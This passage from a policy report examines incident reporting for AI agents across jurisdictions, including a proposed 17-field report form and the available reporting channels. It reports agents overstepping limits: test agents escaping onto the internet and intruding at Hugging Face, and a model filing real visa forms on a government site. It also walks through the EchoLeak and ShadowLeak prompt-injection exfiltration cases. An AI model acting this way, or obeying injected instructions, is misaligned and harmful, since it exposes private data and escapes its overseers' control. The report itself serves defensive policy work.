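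Under CIRCIA, an organisation will not have to report to CISA if it already sends substantially similar information to another federal agency within a similar timeframe, and the two agencies have agreed to share it. The benefit depends on how many of these agreements CISA signs. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026).

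Mutual recognition is much harder to arrange for incident reports than for product labels. Singapore and Germany accept each other's security labels for certain consumer devices because a tester in either country can check the same features of the same device. Authorities use incident reports for different purposes. CERT-In wants to warn other Indian organisations, BaFin wants to know whether a payments firm is stable, and the FTC may be considering an enforcement case. Each country would also have to trust a foreign government with details of its companies' weaknesses. India is unlikely to accept a report to BaFin in place of one to CERT-In, because the Indian deadline expires first.

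### The EU's single entry point

The Commission has proposed a reporting portal for Europe, run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A company would enter its information once, and the portal would pass the report to each authority entitled to it. Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package* lists reports under NIS2, the GDPR and DORA among those the portal would carry, but not reports under the AI Act. DIGITALEUROPE wants the portal to cover AI Act reports too, and to use one common template. The Commission's proposal would also extend the GDPR's reporting deadline from 72 to 96 hours and require a report to the authority only when the risk to people is high.

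The portal would let the payments firm file its reports to BaFin and the Hesse authority together, and the Hesse report would be due on Friday instead of Thursday. The portal would not affect the reports to India, China, Australia or the United States. Alston & Bird describes it as a new way of submitting the information, so it would not itself change what each law requires a company to report.

In March, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden criticised the idea of a single European portal for reporting incidents. Their *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026) argues that most organisations operate in one or a few member states and would gain nothing from it. It also argues that victims need help as well as a form, and that they already know and trust their national response teams. The governments warn that collecting reports of weaknesses from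 27 countries in one place would create an attractive target for attackers. They would rather align deadlines, templates and definitions first, and have ENISA run a website that directs companies to the right national authority.

The security argument has some merit, since an intruder in the portal could read about flaws that companies had not yet fixed. The Commission could reduce that risk by deleting reports after forwarding them. The argument for harmonising definitions first seems stronger, because if two laws define an incident differently, a company using a shared form must still answer both sets of questions. But the governments that want to harmonise first are also protecting their own agencies' control over the reports, and they give up little by promising to align definitions later.

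The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the position that member states agreed on 21 October. The position replaces the European portal with an entry point in each country and an information point at EU level, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). A firm that reports only to German authorities would notice little difference between the two designs, but a group with regulated subsidiaries in ten member states would still have to use ten entry points. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* adds that the position includes provisions on harmonised and cross-border notification, which could help such a group more than the portal would.

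The European Parliament seemed inclined to keep the Commission's version, according to CENTR, which represents Europe's national internet-domain registries. Parliament has to settle its own position before it can negotiate with the member states. Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus* reported on 7 December that Parliament's talks had stopped because of divisions within its largest party group, the centre-right EPP. Until Parliament and the member states reach a deal, the Frankfurt firm will keep filing its two sets of European reports separately.

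## A proposed common incident report for AI agents

The Frankfurt payments firm could file all ten of its reports without telling any authority that the thief had worked through an AI agent, or what the agent had read, stored or done. No security reporting standard for agents exists, so in a September 2026 paper Pustozerova and colleagues list what a report on a compromised agent should contain.

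The paper's two editors, Anastasia Pustozerova and Kathrin Grosse, compared AI agents with other AI systems and took contributions from 23 experts, each writing about their own field. The experts work at universities and at companies including IBM, Qualcomm and Microsoft, and do not necessarily endorse every part of the paper. They know these attacks well, but the editors call the resulting list preliminary, and the paper reports no trial of it on a real incident.

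### What the report would record

An agent reaches a harmful result over many steps, so an incident report has to cover the whole sequence. The proposed list has 17 fields in three groups.

The first group covers the messages between the agent and its user, the text of the agent's reasoning, the origin of any outside data, and everything the agent read or wrote. For a fixed source, such as a published manual, a version number is enough. Investigators need a full copy of any memory the agent could change, because an attacker may have altered it. Much of the text a model works from disappears when the job ends, so someone has to save it while the agent is running.

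The second group describes what the agent could reach, including its tools, its actions on the operating system, the identity it used and the chain of delegation from whoever started the job. The theft of a file may result from a user's request, poisoned data or a malicious tool, and the chain helps to tell these causes apart. The third group applies when several agents work together. It records which agents took part and the messages they exchanged, because a failure can arise from their interaction even if each agent works as designed.

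Several fields are paired, with one recording what the designers allowed and the other what happened. A report would list the tools an agent had and the tools it used, with the exact commands and replies. Pustozerova and colleagues compare this with Android apps, which often request more permissions than they use. The payments firm's report would have shown that its agent had access to Chinese records it never needed. A report would also record how much autonomy the agent was allowed and how much it had in practice, because an employee who approves an agent's code before it runs is in a different position from one who lets the agent run code unsupervised.

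The list is designed for attacks on agents. The paper suggests that the same description could also be used when an agent causes the incident, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents did in the summer. Such a report would need more fields, since the list doesn't include whose system the agent entered or whether the owner knows.

### EchoLeak as a filled-in report

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's email and files. The firm Aim Security discovered it, and it became public in June 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, call it the first real-world "zero-click" prompt injection exploit in a production system, meaning the victim did not have to click on anything. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft fixed the flaw in its own hosted service and knew of no attack on customers.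 The entries below therefore describe a controlled demonstration by researchers.

| Part of the report | Entry for EchoLeak |
|---|---|
| Messages | An email from outside the company, with instructions meant for the assistant |
| Origin of the data | The email, and internal material that Copilot could search |
| Reads and writes | Copilot read internal material beyond the email; no known changes to its memory |
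| Autonomy by design | Copilot could search company material without asking for approval each time |
| Autonomy in effect | Data could leave the company without any action by the user |
| Trust boundary | The stranger's text and the company's own files reached the model together |
| Tools used | Search of company content, and a route for outgoing requests |
| Identity | The permissions of the employee using Copilot |
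| Delegation | From the employee to Copilot; no other agent known |
| Reasoning, access tokens, internal components | Not public |

The official vulnerability records are much shorter and describe a leak of information over the network that requires no special privileges and no action by the user. Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. Another company cannot tell from these scores whether its own assistant has a similar weakness, but it can from the entries in the table, which identify the dangerous combination of reading strangers' text, being able to search private files and being able to send information out.

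ChatGPT's Deep Research feature had the same combination when users connected it to Gmail. Researchers demonstrated an attack on it called ShadowLeak. They reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. The outgoing request came from OpenAI's servers, so a victim's browser and company monitoring might have shown no sign of it, and only OpenAI could have filled in the row on tools.

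### Where the law falls short

EchoLeak would not have required a report under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act even if Copilot had been a high-risk system, because the article applies only to incidents that cause harm and the researchers caused none. The Cyber Resilience Act's duty to report vulnerabilities, which began later, covers only those that attackers are exploiting.

The AI Act's logging rules would not guarantee the evidence either, since they specify no fields for tool calls, memory or delegation, and a slow compromise can outlast the six-month minimum retention period. The EU's Code of Practice for model developers at least acknowledges that a company cannot reconstruct everything afterwards. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends that lawmakers specify what data leading developers must preserve. That would help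 in a case like the Hugging Face intrusion, where the developer ran the agents, but less when a deployer's configuration is at fault, since the deployer holds those records.

### Why the evidence doesn't come together

Suppose a hospital in Sydney uses an agent built on an American model, with a calendar tool from a company in Estonia, and the agent starts sending patient lists to a stranger. The hospital can see the agent's messages, the Estonian company has a record of the calls to its tool, and the American developer may have the model's reasoning. The timestamps in the three sets of logs may not match. The hospital can demand from its suppliers only the records its contracts entitle it to, and Australian police would usually need help from two foreign governments to compel the rest. A common form would let each company fill in its part of the same account, though it would not give anyone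 a right to the underlying records.

Because jurisdictions define incidents differently, some authorities never learn of incidents reported elsewhere. The Hugging Face intrusion fell below California's threshold, but according to GovAI, OpenAI notified EU authorities about it. A comparison of Californian and EU law cited by Schwab and colleagues found no direct EU counterpart to California's "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident". It also found no way to escalate a case on the grounds that the harm would be irreversible.

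Other events probably fall below every threshold. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic reported the episode voluntarily, but another country's consulate with a similar form would have learned of it only from the news.

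Authorities that do receive reports have little duty to pass them on. National authorities in the EU must notify the Commission of serious incidents, but the AI Act doesn't require anyone to warn an affected country outside the EU. Schwab and colleagues found that reporting duties in the twenty jurisdictions they studied mostly use channels borrowed from other fields of regulation, and that four in five of the responsible bodies had mandates that predate general-purpose AI. If a bank supervisor learns that someone has hijacked an AI support agent, it may have no reason to warn the hospitals that use the same product.

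These obstacles slow any joint response. Even though both companies cooperated, five days passed between Hugging Face's disclosure of the attack and OpenAI's announcement that its agents were responsible. *Countries urge AI giants to report cyber incidents faster* (Ng, 2026) reports that several governments pressed OpenAI and Anthropic for faster reports at a closed-door meeting during a Singapore cybersecurity conference in October. The White House's AI task force told developers that month to disclose incidents immediately, and Hoefer reports that it put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process. The United States had also proposed an incident alert system in talks with China in September, according to the headline of OffSeq's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). If each government builds its own channel, developers will have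 more offices to contact, and victims abroad may still not be told.

### Fear of liability, and the dispute over near misses

A company that discloses early may supply evidence for a fine or a lawsuit before it understands what happened. Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, says that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss to competitors. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) therefore advises governments to ensure that taking part in a sharing scheme does not itself trigger a duty to report.

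The Forum's members would have to obey any new reporting law, so they have an interest in a narrow one. But GovAI, which wants a much broader law, also recommends trying out "safe harbours", which legally protect companies that report early and candidly. Australia is exploring similar protection.

The Forum and GovAI disagree about near misses. The Forum would keep reporting them voluntary, because a broad duty could produce so many reports that important ones are missed, and companies would interpret a vague duty differently. GovAI wants to require reports of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also wants independent investigations of the serious ones. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) likewise concludes from the Hugging Face case that information sharing needs better rules.

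OpenAI's experience supports a duty to report, provided that the trigger is simple. Its staff noticed agents on the internet weeks before the intrusion, but the company missed the significance. A voluntary scheme would have depended on the same people recognising that they had something worth sharing. A duty to report whenever a test agent gets onto the internet without permission requires much less judgement, and it would produce far fewer reports than a duty to report every anomaly.

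### Channels that could carry the reports

Five existing channels could carry at least part of such a report:

| Channel | What it carries | What it has done so far | Main gap for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD reporting framework | Harm, or plausible harm, from AI | Set out a common form in 2025 | No fields for tool calls, memory or delegation |
| CVE numbers | Flaws in particular products | Numbered EchoLeak and several other agent flaws | Describe a flaw, not an event |
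| National response teams | Cyber incidents | Collect mandatory reports in India and the EU | Procedures built around ordinary attacks |
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Anonymised AI incidents | Opened in 2024 with help from more than 15 companies | Contributors only |
| Frontier Model Forum | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Six developers have exchanged information | No deployers or victims |

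The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has the most international reporting form. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) collects 88 possible criteria from four existing databases and frameworks, keeps the ten that appear in at least three of them, and adds 19 more. Only seven of the resulting 29 are mandatory, including a description, the type of harm and how the AI was involved. The date, country, system name and company behind the system are all optional, so a report with every mandatory field filled in might still be useless for attribution.

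The form does have fields for how much autonomy a system had, on a four-step scale, and whether several AI systems interacted. It also covers "hazards", events that could plausibly have led to harm, so it could be used to report EchoLeak, which Article 73 doesn't cover. Perset and colleagues expect countries to adapt the form, and an authority could add the 17 agent fields as an annex without waiting for a new international agreement.

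The OECD planned to test the form by letting people submit reports to its AI Incidents Monitor. The monitor had previously relied on the press, and the OECD's January talk *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026) still described it as tracking global mainstream media. A monitor that relies on the press misses intrusions that journalists do not know about. It would have missed the breach of Australia's Medicare portal for three months.

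The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, run by the American non-profit MITRE, gives each published software flaw a number so that researchers and administrators in different countries know they mean the same one. It worked well for EchoLeak, which Microsoft could fix once for everybody. It is less useful for attribution, because even if every flaw that OpenAI's agents exploited at Hugging Face had a number, the list would not identify OpenAI. A failure that arises only when several sound components interact may also have no single product to attach a number to.

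National computer emergency response teams are better placed in the first hours. They can help a victim directly, and many know whom to call abroad because they belong to FIRST, a worldwide association of such teams. Their guidance on AI is still developing. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), presented at NIST's workshop in May, explained that an attack on an AI system fits the working definition that NIST shares with the US cybersecurity agency CISA. An AI that helps an attacker deceive people is a different case. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) cited the government's AI Action Plan, which calls for adding AI to existing response frameworks. Of the five channels, these teams are probably the best for urgent warnings, but a team that receives an email about a "website flaw" also has to recognise that an agent was involved.

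MITRE's AI Incident Sharing scheme opened in autumn 2024. An organisation that submits an incident can join a community that receives anonymised data about other members' incidents, as IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative* (2024) explains. MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) compares the scheme to CVE and to a similar programme MITRE runs for aviation. Access to other members' data gives companies a reason to contribute, but because the data stays inside the community, outsiders cannot judge how much the scheme has collected. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, MITRE's form covers AI systems in general and lacks the details specific to agents.

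The six participants in the Frontier Model Forum's March 2025 agreement are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may share information about flaws in models, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate them, and dangerous capabilities, and may use what they learn only for safety and security. The Forum's *Progress Update* says that they have exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The Forum also says this led to concrete improvements, but outsiders have no other evidence of this. Hugging Face and Services Australia are not participants, and the Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting. It plans to try sharing with other leading developers and is exploring how to share with governments.

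A channel run by large developers also misses incidents involving agents built on models anyone can download. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for independent reporting of such incidents. It cites a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models, running on local machines, could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If a criminal released such a worm, no developer would have logs to search, and the first useful reports would have to come from the victims.

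On 28 October, at a virtual meeting hosted by Finland and Norway, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed that countries join a voluntary pilot for reporting serious AI failures and near misses across borders. Governments, businesses and other users would report these events even when no law requires it. Participants would first agree on categories and on what to record, and then look for a secure way to exchange reports. The 17 fields would be a natural starting point for the first step. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) notes that the hosts promised expert talks but gave no timetable, and that they did not say in their statement that anyone had accepted the pilot.

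### Leaks, attacks on the reports and trade secrets

Pustozerova and colleagues raise several objections to their own proposal. The most obvious is that a detailed report can cause a second leak. An agent's messages contain customers' data, and the list also includes the authentication tokens that the agent used. Anyone who read a report containing a working token could use it to access the system, so the firm would have to cancel the token first and report only an identifier for it. More generally, the paper distinguishes what a firm should log from what it should disclose, but leaves open where to draw the line.

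Attackers could also exploit the reporting system. A hijacked agent might alter its logs, and an attacker who knows the form could design an attack that leaves nothing to enter in it. Someone might attack a company only to force it to reveal confidential details in its incident report. If a company uses an agent to write its reports, an attacker could hijack that agent too.

Even if an authority publishes only totals, a company may be able to guess who reported an incident. Suppose the authority publishes the number of incidents in a category once it has received at least five reports in that category. A company could file four false reports in a narrow category that fits its main competitor. If the total is then published, the company knows that somebody else has reported an incident and can guess that it was the competitor.

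Authorities could verify who is reporting, which would make false reports harder to file. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes logs in which each entry is mathematically linked to the one before, which makes later changes detectable. It also proposes restricting access to incident databases to vetted people and designated monitoring systems. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest different versions of a report for the public, for courts and for engineers who need to reproduce the attack. In standard reports, they prefer fixed categories to free text, with each category broad enough to contain many incidents.

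Reporting incidents in broad categories protects privacy but makes attribution harder, because attribution often depends on an unusual detail. A form limited to such categories would leave out the clues that connected OpenAI's investigation with Hugging Face's. A shared form can therefore warn other companies about a type of attack, but investigators will still need a confidential channel between the affected firms to match their logs.

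The hardest objection to answer is that a full report would expose trade secrets by revealing how a company's agents reason and divide their work. The paper cites the treaty banning biological weapons as a warning, because fear of exposing intellectual property has contributed to under-reporting under it. Its counterexample is European aviation, where the law combines mandatory and voluntary reports, removes names from them and generally does not punish people for honest mistakes.

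A reporting duty can coexist with candour, as it does in aviation, but aviation's practice of removing names will not transfer easily to the largest AI developers. Thousands of pilots and mechanics file aviation reports, so removing a name conceals the person quite well. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, and a report about an unreleased model that escaped from a hacking test would point to one of them even with every name removed. Anonymity would work better for deployers because there are far more of them. Legal protection for prompt reports would probably do more than anonymity to encourage candour from developers.

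The form also has to be short enough to complete during an emergency. The paper leaves open which fields should be mandatory, and warns that too much paperwork could cause further failures. The payments firm had six hours to send its first report to India. It could have named the agent, its tools and its permissions in that time, but reconstructing every message and memory write would have taken days. A sensible rule would require the firm to send the short description at once and preserve the remaining records.
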